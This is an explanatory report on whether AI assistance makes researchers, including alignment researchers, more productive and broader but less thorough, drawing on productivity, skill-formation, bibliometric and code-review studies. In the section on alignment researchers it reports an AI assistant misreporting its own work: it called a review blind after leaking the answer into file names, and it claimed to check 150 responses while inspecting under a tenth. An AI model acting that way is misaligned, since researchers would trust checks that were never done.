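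In the second quarter of 2026, the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Anthropic reported this figure in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, and cautioned that it almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures lines of code, not their quality. In March, the company polled 130 members of its research teams, and their median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

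Some of the additional code came from work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic describes its staff as "moving faster and covering a broader surface" and says they now generate far more ideas than the company can pursue. Code review has also become a bottleneck.

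Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa's simplest model, in which the output of research depends on code C and everything else N, such as thinking and writing, is

Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

where β is the share of working time that goes on coding. If β is one half and AI doesn't help with anything except code, then eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8.

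Kwa's estimate varies only between 2.75 and 3.1, depending on how well code can replace other kinds of work. If extra code is of little use without extra thinking, researchers will shift their time away from coding, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI had made coding more than 20 times faster. If code is a good replacement for other work, they will spend almost all their time on it, and a speed-up of about four times is enough to produce the same increase.

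Other assumptions affect the estimate more. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines per task; in METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many. Adjusting for this too, using a middle value of 1.83, lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5.

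Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thinks this relies too much on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real increase in code may be closer to 2.5 times than eight times. In Kwa's simplest model, that would make research output only about 1.6 times as large.

Kwa's examples of "barely useful" code at METR include a chart of how a project's tasks depend on one another, a web interface for watching agents at work, and code that redid a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. The first two are conveniences, but redoing the statistics to see whether a result survives adds depth, and it is the kind of optional work that AI was supposed to make practical. It may well have been a poor use of time in that case, since most sanity checks find nothing. But counting only the checks that change a result undervalues checking,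 because nobody knows beforehand which ones those will be.

In Kwa's simplest model, researchers produce eight times as much code but spend the same number of hours on everything else, so each line gets an eighth as much thinking, reading and discussion. This needn't be a problem if the extra code runs the same experiment on more models, but if it goes into eight separate projects, each project gets an eighth of that time. These two cases can't be told apart from the amount of merged code.

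### What people learn when AI does the work

A researcher who uses an assistant to move into a new subject still has to notice when a result in that subject looks wrong. Shen and Tamkin ran the most relevant controlled trial through Anthropic's fellowship programme and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers through a crowd-work platform and paid them $150 each. All used Python regularly and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once.

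The participants had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks with the Trio library. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without using AI.

The group with AI scored about 4 points lower out of 27, a gap that Shen and Tamkin put at 17%. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them to recognise such errors. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some people spent a long time writing questions to the assistant. However, everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

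How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six patterns.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it repeatedly to debug or check code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
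| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and participants chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in learning. The pattern is still plausible. Participants who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix an error were the slowest and learned the least.

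None of the participants in Shen and Tamkin's study were alignment researchers, and they spent about half an hour learning a programming library. An alignment researcher may spend months on a subject and get regular criticism from colleagues. Today's agents also need much less input than a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect people would learn even less with them, since composing a question at least makes people think about the task.

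Other experiments have found similar effects. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available on request, then without it again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the last phase. People also asked more often when help cost them less, which is relevant as AI tools become cheaper and easier to use. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies have repeatedly found that AI improves immediate performance while later performance without it stays flat or falls, though the result varies with how people use the AI. Nobody has measured whether this happens on a large scale in ordinary work.

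For a researcher, losing some skills may be harmless. Forgetting how to write plotting code hardly matters if she never writes it again. Losing the ability to debug an experiment matters much more, because she could mistake the effect of a bug for a discovery.

### What is known about alignment researchers

No published study has measured how thoroughly alignment researchers worked, or how many projects they took on, before and after they adopted AI. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* dates from December 2022, before researchers had coding agents. The only later evidence is a few indications in company data and some first-hand accounts.

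In Anthropic's study of its staff, the Alignment & Safety team devoted 7.5% of its Claude Code use to front-end development, a larger share than any other team, often to visualise its data. This work could be a nonessential extra, or it could help researchers see what their data contains.

One researcher's account suggests that AI tools can help researchers look closely at their data. *MATS 9 retrospective and advice* (Kane, 2026) describes three months as a fellow at MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors. Kane had Claude write a small script that displays conversations from a dataset in colour. This made the data pleasant enough to read that Kane actually reviewed it before using it for training.

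Kane also ran into a limit on breadth. When Kane tried to run four real experiments at once, all of them had critical logical flaws, because Kane could not keep four experiments in mind well enough to supervise Claude properly. After some bad experiences, Kane settled on having two copies of Claude work on completely different experiments, sometimes with one or two more doing small pieces of analysis. This is a direct report of an alignment researcher doing more projects and doing each one worse, but also of that researcher noticing the problem and cutting back.

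Some of the flaws were hard to see from the assistant's summaries. Kane would ask Claude to run a blind review, in which another copy of the model reads a dataset and guesses what behaviour it shows. Claude often put the name of the behaviour in the file name, then reported that the review had been blind. When asked to check 150 responses one by one, it might look at fewer than a tenth of them. A researcher who trusted these reports would believe a project had passed checks that were never properly done.

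The habits of Kane's team had other causes too. The team spent about five of its 12 weeks exploring ideas before choosing a project, while most teams, as far as Kane could tell, spent two weeks at most. The mentors encouraged this, so it shouldn't be attributed to AI. The mentors also questioned the team's results every Thursday, and Kane sometimes learned at these meetings that the team had spent a full day on an experiment that could never have worked. After submitting a paper to a conference, Kane planned to continue the same research to add stronger results, rather than move on as soon as a result was publishable.

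In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a researcher in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, predicted that 6 to 12 months of better tools would make the team's work three to five times faster than a year earlier, even if the models stopped improving. At the time, the team was testing methods on toy models. Agents could do much of this work, which involved repeatedly changing part of the training process, running a batch of experiments that took less than an hour, and checking fairly clear metrics.

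Two months later, the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The team had switched to real models, on which experiments took more than three hours and the metrics were less clear. The researchers now had to think hard about which variants were worth trying. If they had chosen their work only by how much time AI saved, they would have stayed with toy models, where AI could help most.

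## Whether scientists who use AI range over more subjects

Researchers who choose work by how much time AI saves might enter subjects that used to be too hard to learn, or they might crowd into the few subjects that suit the tools. Studies of published papers have found signs of both.

### More fields per scientist

*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed the publications of 775,323 scientists, most of them in or near biomedicine. Each had at least three recent papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research, and at least three publications from before 2022. The study sorted their papers into 26 broad fields, such as medicine, engineering and computer science.

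The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025. The share who published in a field new to them rose from 30.4% to 35.5%. From 2011 to 2022, the average number of fields had been rising slowly, while the share entering new fields had been flat or falling. If those trends had continued, the 2025 figures would have been about 2.4 fields and 29%.

Someone who publishes more papers has more chances to publish in another field. Zheng and colleagues controlled for the number of papers and compared scientists with their own earlier records, and still found a rise in breadth. The much smaller sample of Nee and colleagues suggests that the number of papers explains part of this rise. Established scientists in 2023–2025 were broader than those in 2010–2014 by 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1 when judged by everything they had published in the previous five years, but by only 0.017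 when judged by their last ten papers. The smaller difference is compatible with no change.

To measure how far these scientists had moved, Zheng and colleagues compared the references in each paper with those its author had used over the previous three years. The average distance between the two fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025, only slightly above its 2011 level.

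Another of their analyses bears more directly on the worry about depth. They grouped each scientist's papers into research agendas by shared references and found that new agendas became more common after 2022. Part of the increase came from single papers that shared no references with the rest of the person's work. These could be from scientists who worked on a subject briefly and then moved on. They could also be solid contributions to a colleague's project, since the average scientist's co-authors came from 5.2 fields in 2025, compared with 4.4 predicted by the earlier trend.

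### Whether AI is the reason

Zheng and colleagues used word frequencies to estimate what fraction of each paper's sentences AI had written, because they couldn't see who had used a language model. The average estimate was 5% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so an estimate of that size is mostly error. By 2025 the average was 19%.

They then compared 244,062 scientists whose papers from 2023–2025 averaged more than 15% with 211,911 who averaged less than 5%. They matched the two groups on career stage, main field, type of country and recent output. Scientists whose papers showed strong signs of AI writing worked in more fields and entered new ones more often, and the gap grew after 2023.

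But the scientists who adopted AI already worked in more fields before 2023, when hardly anyone could have been using these tools. That part of the gap must come from selection, because scientists who already ranged more widely were more likely to start writing with AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adopters worked in 2.6 fields in 2022 and 3.2 in 2025, while the others went from 2.2 to 2.5. Someone who looked only at 2025 would see a difference of 0.7 and might credit AI with all of it, although 0.4 already existed in 2022. AI might not have caused the remaining 0.3 either. If adopters had more money or more foreign colleagues, they could have broadened faster anyway.

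Zheng and colleagues call this "selection-plus-reinforcement" and claim no causal effect. Other things also changed after 2022, including funding and the habit of working with distant colleagues that the pandemic left behind. And the score detects AI in the writing, while the scientist may have done the research without it. (It is still a reasonable clue. In a survey of 816 scientists that they cite, those who wrote with AI were 2.2 to 5.6 times more likely to use it for other research tasks too.)

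One result fits poorly with the idea that AI caused most of the change. Young scientists showed the strongest signs of AI writing, yet the distance between their new references and their earlier ones hardly grew. The increase was clearest among the most senior scientists, whose average distance rose from 0.223 to 0.256. Zheng and colleagues suggest that senior scientists have the security and resources to change direction, while junior ones need to become known for something. If they're right, how far scientists move from their earlier subjects depends less on access to AI than on their freedom to change direction.

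### A narrower range among AI papers

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, studied 41.3 million papers published since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples, to recognise from a title and abstract whether a paper had used AI. Its classifications agreed well with those of human experts (an F1-score of 0.875, where 1 is perfect).

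The model identified 310,957 AI papers (0.75% of the total). The most common methods included support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Chatbots are a small part of this record. If a chemist has Claude write her analysis code but doesn't mention it in the abstract, her paper is counted as not using AI.

Selection may also explain part of the threefold gap in output between scientists who used AI and those who didn't, because prolific scientists have more chances to write at least one AI paper. But a gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers.

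To measure the range of topics, they used a second language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. Within each discipline they then

1. drew 1,000 AI papers at random and found the centre of their points,
2. measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper,
3. did the same for 1,000 papers without AI, and
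4. repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times.

The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. This distance depends on the most unusual paper in each sample, so a few outliers could sway it, but a measure of how evenly the papers were spread also pointed to a narrower focus. The abstract describes the result as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but the result only compares AI papers with other papers. Science as a whole could have kept or widened its range while the AI papers clustered within it.

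*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) found the same bunching in a much larger collection of 227 million works, this time including computer science. It also found that a classifier misses many AI papers if it reads only abstracts. In a sample of about 348,000 PLOS ONE articles, abstracts revealed AI methods in 2.1% and full texts in 7.6%. Hao and colleagues probably missed many AI papers for the same reason.

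To find out why AI papers cluster, Hao and colleagues checked whether AI had spread most in topics that were already popular, highly cited or well funded. They found almost no connection, but AI had spread most where data were plentiful.

They also found 22% less engagement among the papers that follow up AI research. Engagement is the share of pairs, among papers citing the same earlier one, in which one paper cites the other. Ten such papers form 45 pairs, so if nine pairs had a citation between them after an ordinary paper, about seven would after an AI paper. Pairs without a citation usually dealt with less similar topics, but the closest of them were far more alike than the closest pairs with one. Some of these scientists were probably duplicating work they didn't know about. This matters for depth as well as breadth, since a later paper is one place where someone might extend a thin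 result or find the mistake in it.

### How individuals can spread out while a field converges

The four alignment researchers in the earlier example dropped two subjects, but a field can converge without dropping any. In a hypothetical field, ten scientists each study a different subject and write two papers a year on it. One of the subjects, medical imaging, has far more data than the rest. AI then gives each scientist time for two extra papers a year, and they all write them about imaging.

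| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 20 | 40 |
| Average subjects per scientist | 1 | 1.9 |
| Subjects the group covers | 10 | 10 |
| Share of papers about imaging | 10% | 55% |

Nine of the ten scientists now work on more subjects than before and none has dropped a subject, yet more than half of the group's work is now about imaging. Counting fields per person would therefore show broadening, while analyzing how the papers cluster would show narrowing.

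Zheng and colleagues' data don't show the pattern in the table, so this doesn't seem to explain both studies. They measured how unevenly papers were distributed over more than 3,000 topics, and in the major fields the distribution became more even after 2022. Scientists who published outside their main field also spread out more widely instead of moving into the same few areas. If scientists had been crowding into imaging or a similar subject, both measures should have moved the other way.

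The difference between the tools may explain this better. A neural network that finds tumours needs thousands of labelled scans, so scientists can use one only where somebody has collected them. A chatbot that explains an unfamiliar literature or fixes broken code is useful in almost any field. The older kind of AI may therefore have drawn scientists towards subjects with plenty of data, while the newer kind may let them spread out over more subjects. Hao and colleagues found that results for papers from 2023 onwards were consistent with earlier periods, but they call that analysis preliminary, and it still counted only AI methods that could be identified from a paper's title or abstract.

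Both results can also be true, because AI papers are such a small share of the total that they can cluster tightly without making the rest of science less varied.

Measures of topic variety can easily mislead, though. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms in random pairs of papers, drawn from 2.5 million full texts. Biomedical papers seemed to grow much more alike after 2022, but most of the change disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about licences, data sharing and authors' roles. Journals had standardised their formats, which made the range of subjects appear to narrow. In physics and mathematics, variety hardly changed.

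### Fewer tasks for each person

Breadth can also mean how many different jobs someone does within a project. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* examines this in 117,211 papers from PLOS ONE, which requires authors to state who did what. It sorts the work into six kinds: ideas, data and coding, execution, writing, funding, and coordination.

Until 2022, authors were taking on more kinds of work and overlapping more with one another, but both trends then reversed. In 2022 the average author did a little over three kinds of work, and by 2025 that average had fallen by 0.08, or roughly one fewer assignment per paper in a team of ten. The share of the team that contributed to ideas fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share that contributed to writing fell by 2.7. Nearly all of the change occurred in new teams, while teams whose exact members had published together before changed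 little.

Zheng and colleagues report a similar decline, but about 94% of the papers in that part of their study also came from PLOS journals, so it is weaker confirmation than it seems. Neither study shows that AI caused the change.

Someone with a narrower job can still work on a wider range of subjects. A statistician who stops helping with the writing can analyse data for a heart study, a bird survey and a trial of teaching methods in the same year. The work could become less thorough, though, because when one person does an analysis that two used to share, nobody else on the team may know it well enough to notice an error. However, in Zheng and colleagues' data, the share of papers that credited someone with validation, or checking the results, rose slightly from 54.1% to 55.2%. Papers with stronger signs of AI writing were also more likely to credit someone with validation, but contribution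 statements don't show how much checking anyone did.

### Computer science and alignment

Hao and colleagues wanted to study scientists who apply AI to other subjects, so they left out computer science and mathematics, where most papers that develop AI methods appear. But most empirical alignment research belongs to computer science, so their 4.63% figure may not apply to alignment researchers.

Bekkerman and colleagues offer a closer comparison, a study of 440,000 computer science papers. Topics in these papers have grown more alike at an almost constant rate since 2015, which they attribute to the field gathering around deep learning and, later, generative AI. The narrowing began years before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after about 2021, so language models used as research assistants didn't start it and, up to 2025, don't seem to have sped it up. The data don't cover the coding agents of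 2026.

The rise in fields per person is also hard to apply to alignment. A researcher who moves from debate to sparse autoencoders to deception tests has changed subject twice, but all three count as computer science, a single field in Zheng and colleagues' measure. Their sample also consists of people who publish in a biomedical archive, and they counted only journal and conference papers, while alignment researchers publish much of their work as preprints and online posts. Scientists in engineering, computer science and the other physical sciences broadened more than the rest of the sample, which is at most a hint about alignment researchers.

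Hao and colleagues' explanation may apply to alignment research better than their number does. In alignment, the equivalent of data-rich subjects is subjects with open code and ready-made models. Questions without these, such as how to define deceptive alignment, could lose attention even if nobody decides they matter less. But a general assistant, unlike a tumour detector, can also help with reading and argument, so it should draw researchers toward the better-supplied subjects less strongly than machine learning did in biology.

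The results on teams are relevant to programmes such as MATS, which form new groups for a few months at a time. New teams are the ones that changed after 2022, and these groups have no settled habits about who checks whose work.

If alignment researchers do start to range more widely, how much their work suffers will depend partly on whether they get to know each subject. Nee and colleagues compared citations to papers published up to 2022. Papers whose author had one standard deviation more experience in the subfield had citation scores about 8% higher, while the breadth of the author's earlier work made little difference. Authors who were both broad and experienced did best, and broad authors with little experience of the subfield did considerably worse. Citations reflect attention more than thoroughness, however.

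## Whether the extra output is thinner

A scientist who writes three papers in the time that two used to take may have put less work into each, or done the same work faster. Telling which requires measuring the work that went into each paper. Most studies so far have instead counted papers and used rough measures of quality, such as whether a journal accepted them.

### Polished prose and weaker papers

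For *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dated January 2018 to June 2024. To recognise AI writing, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They counted an author as an adopter from the author's first paper whose abstract looked AI-written.

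After that date, adopters posted more papers than similar authors who hadn't adopted: 36% more on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gain ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries (on arXiv) to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions (on bioRxiv). AI therefore seems to have helped most those authors who take longest to write in English. Writing up is required work, so in Duede and colleagues' model, saving time on it would lower thoroughness.

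Kusumegi and colleagues scored each abstract for complexity, using the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the preprint had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. They didn't measure thoroughness. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for all 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine learning conference, showed the same reversal.

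The researchers conclude that complex AI prose often disguises weak work. But the reversal doesn't establish that AI-assisted papers are weaker on average. Suppose journals accept 40% of plainly written papers and 50% of complex ones without AI, and the rates swap with AI. If half the papers in each group are complex, journals accept 45% of both groups. The reversal may occur because complexity in an AI-assisted paper partly reflects how much of the text the AI wrote, and authors with little to report may have AI write the most.

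Publication by June 2024 is a poor measure of quality, because a careful paper posted that spring would usually still have been under review. Kusumegi and colleagues reduced this problem by controlling for the month of posting, but journals also reject thorough papers with dull results. The ICLR scores are a better measure because experts had read the submissions. But reviewers reward novelty as well as care, so a paper with one lucky experiment can score higher than one with six robustness checks.

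### A gain that can come from nothing

The size of the increase in output is disputed. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) showed that dating an author's adoption of AI from their first flagged paper can produce an apparent gain even if AI has no effect.

Imagine authors who never use AI and who flip a coin each month to decide whether to post two papers or none, so they average one a month. A useless detector flags each paper at random, with a 20% chance. In 100 typical months, the authors post nothing in 50 and two papers in each of the other 50. In 32 of the months with papers (64%), neither paper is flagged. The 82 months without a flag therefore contain 64 papers, or 0.78 a month.

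The month before an author's first flag is always one of these unflagged months, so its average is 0.78. The months after the first flag can be flagged or unflagged, so their average is 1. The authors therefore seem to have become 28% more productive after "adopting" AI.

Renault and colleagues then rebuilt the arXiv part of the study and found a gain of about 43%. They also found a gain of about 45% when they replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", 35% when they flagged papers at random, and 12% when they ran the AI detector on papers from before ChatGPT. The journal PNAS has since published their critique, according to RITM, Renault's research centre at Université Paris-Saclay.

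Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that the artefact exists but argue that it can't explain the whole gain. The artefact grows with the share of papers flagged, so they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, 14.7%, for comparison. The gain measured with the detector was still about 13% larger than the gain with random flags. With a stricter detector, which flagged 5.4% of papers, the difference was 20%.

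They also tried methods that avoid the problem. In one, they identified adopters from papers posted in 2023, then compared those authors' output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17%, or 25% with the stricter detector. The same comparison on data from before ChatGPT showed almost no change. This method has no control group, so the gain includes any general growth in posting between 2022 and 2024. Another comparison, which used authors who adopted later or never as controls, gave a difference of about 7%, which should be an underestimate.

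In Renault and colleagues' tests on real data, randomly flagging a tenth of papers produced an apparent gain of 17%, and flagging a fifth produced one of 36%. At the rate the detector flags papers, the artefact would be roughly 25%, more than half of the published arXiv estimate of 36%. Kusumegi and colleagues object that random flags also pick up some of the real increase, because authors who write more get flagged more. Even so, a real difference of between 7% and 25% on arXiv seems more likely than the published estimate, and neither group claims to have shown that AI caused it. The dispute is only about how many papers people wrote, so it doesn't affect the finding about complex prose.

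### More drafts from social scientists

The preprints date from when AI mostly helped with writing. Coding agents can also do the analysis, and Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) compares researchers who use them with those who don't. The company surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026, and 20% of them used a coding agent more than once a week.

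Over the previous six months, these users had started about 10% more empirical projects, posted about 75% more working papers, and sent out more grant proposals than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage. But there was no evidence that they had submitted more new papers to journals or returned revised ones faster.

In absolute terms, users started about a quarter of a project more than non-users and posted about half a working paper more. Combined with the percentages, these differences imply that non-users started around 2.5 projects in six months and posted 0.7 working papers, or 27 for every 100 projects. Users posted about 42 for every 100. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the larger change comes after a project has begun. Agent users may be finishing work they would once have abandoned, which would be a gain in depth, or posting drafts they would once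 have kept to themselves, as Duede and colleagues' model predicts when required work gets faster.

Journal submissions might have helped to distinguish these cases, but agents were so new that the papers may not have had time to reach a journal. Anthropic also suggests that agents are better at getting a project running than at perfecting a paper for submission. If so, they speed up the stages that make researchers less thorough but do little for the stage that would make them more thorough.

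The survey can't show that agents caused any of these differences. Anthropic recruited people for a study that offered access to its own tools, and early adopters may already have been more productive. The survey also included no questions about quality. It is the starting point for an experiment in which Anthropic gives randomly chosen researchers access to Claude Code. Because the choice is random, the groups shouldn't differ in their enthusiasm for AI. The experiment was still under way when Anthropic published the survey results in May 2026. Anthropic plans to examine the content of the resulting work as well as its quantity, which would make this the most direct test so far of whether agents make research thinner.

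### Twice as many code changes, with less human review

Software developers leave a more detailed record than scientists do. Each pull request, a proposed change to shared code, has a size, a list of reviewers and a later history.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The average developer's output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper estimates that AI multiplied output by between 1.5 and 2.09, depending on how much of the company-wide rise AI explains.

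The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't meeting the target just by cutting the same work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. By these measures, developers doubled their output without lowering its quality.

Human review got thinner. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share reviewed automatically rose from 19% to 84%. Because the company's total number of pull requests had tripled, people were still commenting on about two-thirds more pull requests than before.

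This makes the result about reversals less reassuring, because developers undo a change only if somebody notices a problem. He and his colleagues caution that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. Missing such problems would matter even more in research. A broken payment page brings complaints within hours, but a script that scores a model's answers wrongly can go unnoticed because it still produces a plausible number.

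AI developers' own code shows a similar trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines code review at 224 organisations that build AI or run notable AI projects. Human reviewers now write about half as many comments per line of code as they did in early 2024. Part of the drop may come from wordier code. If AI uses nearly twice as many lines to do the same job, as in Kwa's middle estimate, reviewers could be writing almost as many comments per job as before. However, the decline also appears in pull requests with no detectable AI involvement.

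### Much more code, slightly more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The full set of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%. The number of projects a developer worked on in a week rose by 50%, and releases (packaged versions meant for users) rose by 30%.

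The figure for releases leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish a release on their own. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, so each release had about 85% more commits behind it than before. Developers may have been testing and improving their software more before releasing it, or starting things they never finished, or AI may produce many commits of little value. Commit counts alone can't separate these possibilities.

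Demirer and colleagues favour another explanation, that people can't keep up with the later stages. Eastwood's account of the study for MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports their view that developers still have to test and polish their software, and that these tasks may hold up releases even when AI writes the code. Such a bottleneck protects depth if developers wait for that work to be done, but harms it if they skip the work, as reviewers at He and colleagues' company increasingly did when they approved changes without comment.

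Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. New apps became more common in most of them, but the total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share didn't attract even a small audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

### One survey, hundreds of similar papers

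The clearest examples of thin research come from medicine. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines around 10,000 people every two years. Anyone can download the results and analyse them easily with free software. A researcher can pick one factor, such as sleep, and one illness, such as asthma, and report whether the two are correlated.

*Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this type. About four a year appeared between 2014 and 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by early October.

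Twenty-eight of the papers linked a single factor to depression. By the usual standard for significance, about one in 20 factors with no connection to depression would appear to have one by chance. A team that tested all 28 together would have needed a stricter standard to allow for this. When Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction, 15 of the 28 results were no longer significant. Some of those 15 may still be true, but the original papers presented them with more confidence than the evidence supported.

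Many authors also ignored data that they could have downloaded. Of 14 papers about one marker of inflammation, only four used all the available years. One paper on its connection with diabetes covered 2003–2018 and another covered 2017–2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020. Adding the missing years is one of the easiest robustness checks.

Other authors repeated existing work. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers that matched at least one other in both the factor and the illness they studied. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three of the 411 reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. The link disappeared in a more careful study that took diet quality and access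 to food into account. Together, the three papers were cited 15 times as often as the more careful study.

These papers are thin by almost any definition, but the evidence that AI produced them is circumstantial. Maupin and colleagues had language models rewrite three published papers with altered numbers. Each rewrite took about two hours, and none would have raised a warning in a leading plagiarism checker. People could therefore use AI to mass-produce such papers, but the experiment doesn't show that they did.

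The timing points to other causes as well. Suchak and colleagues' figures imply 11 papers in 2021, 33 in 2022 and 82 in 2023. The number tripled in 2022, before ChatGPT could have made much difference, since OpenAI released it only at the end of that November. Ready-made software had already made the analysis easy, and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to researchers who need publications, had a reason to exploit that. AI may have helped the surge continue after it had started for other reasons.

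Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, looked for the same pattern in 36 health datasets. According to GRADE Working Group's *Do You Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026), a summary for reviewers of medical evidence, researchers published about 11,577 more papers from nine of the datasets in 2025 than earlier trends predicted. The excess was around half of all papers based on those nine datasets. Titles also became more uniform. For one dataset, the share containing "trends" rose from 20% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. The researchers treat this as a sign of AI use, although people copying a template by hand would produce it too.

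### References that don't exist

Invented references are a more specific sign of AI use, because language models are known to produce them. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers citing a work that didn't exist rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

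Anyone who looked up the reference would have found the problem in a minute, so these papers went without at least one easy check. They are still fewer than 0.4% of the total. The audit also can't measure how many authors cited real papers they hadn't read. That makes it harder to interpret another finding by Kusumegi and colleagues, that adopters cited more books and more recent, less famous papers. Adopters may have read more widely, or they may have cited an assistant's suggestions without opening them.

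### Where the evidence is strongest

| Evidence | More output? | Less depth in each piece? | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprints (Kusumegi and colleagues) | Yes, but probably less than first reported | Possibly, judging by publication and reviewers' scores | AI-like wording in abstracts |
| Social scientists (Anthropic) | More projects and drafts, no more journal submissions | Not measured | Researchers' own reports |
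| Company code (He and colleagues) | Yes | No sign of it in the code, but less human review | Usage records |
| GitHub (Demirer and colleagues) | Much more code, somewhat more releases | Unclear | Usage records and public activity |
| NHANES papers (Suchak, Maupin and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Circumstantial |
| Invented references (Retraction Watch) | Not measured | Yes, in a small share of papers | Strong |

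The best evidence of thin work comes from the NHANES papers, where the role of AI is least certain. The two software studies have the best records of who used AI, but they don't show that the work became thinner. Together, these studies make it likely that AI increases output and that checking doesn't keep up, but they don't establish that a typical researcher who adopts AI does less thorough work.

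For alignment, the ICLR submissions and the AI developers' code are the closest comparisons, since much alignment research is machine learning and depends on similar code. The NHANES papers are a more distant comparison, but alignment studies can be produced in the same way. Anyone can download an open model and a set of test prompts, pick one behaviour and one condition, and report whether they are associated. A field with few paper mills may avoid most of the duplicates, but 28 honest teams that each test one condition would still have the problem that Suchak and colleagues found with depression.

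## What automated researchers do when trying an idea is cheap

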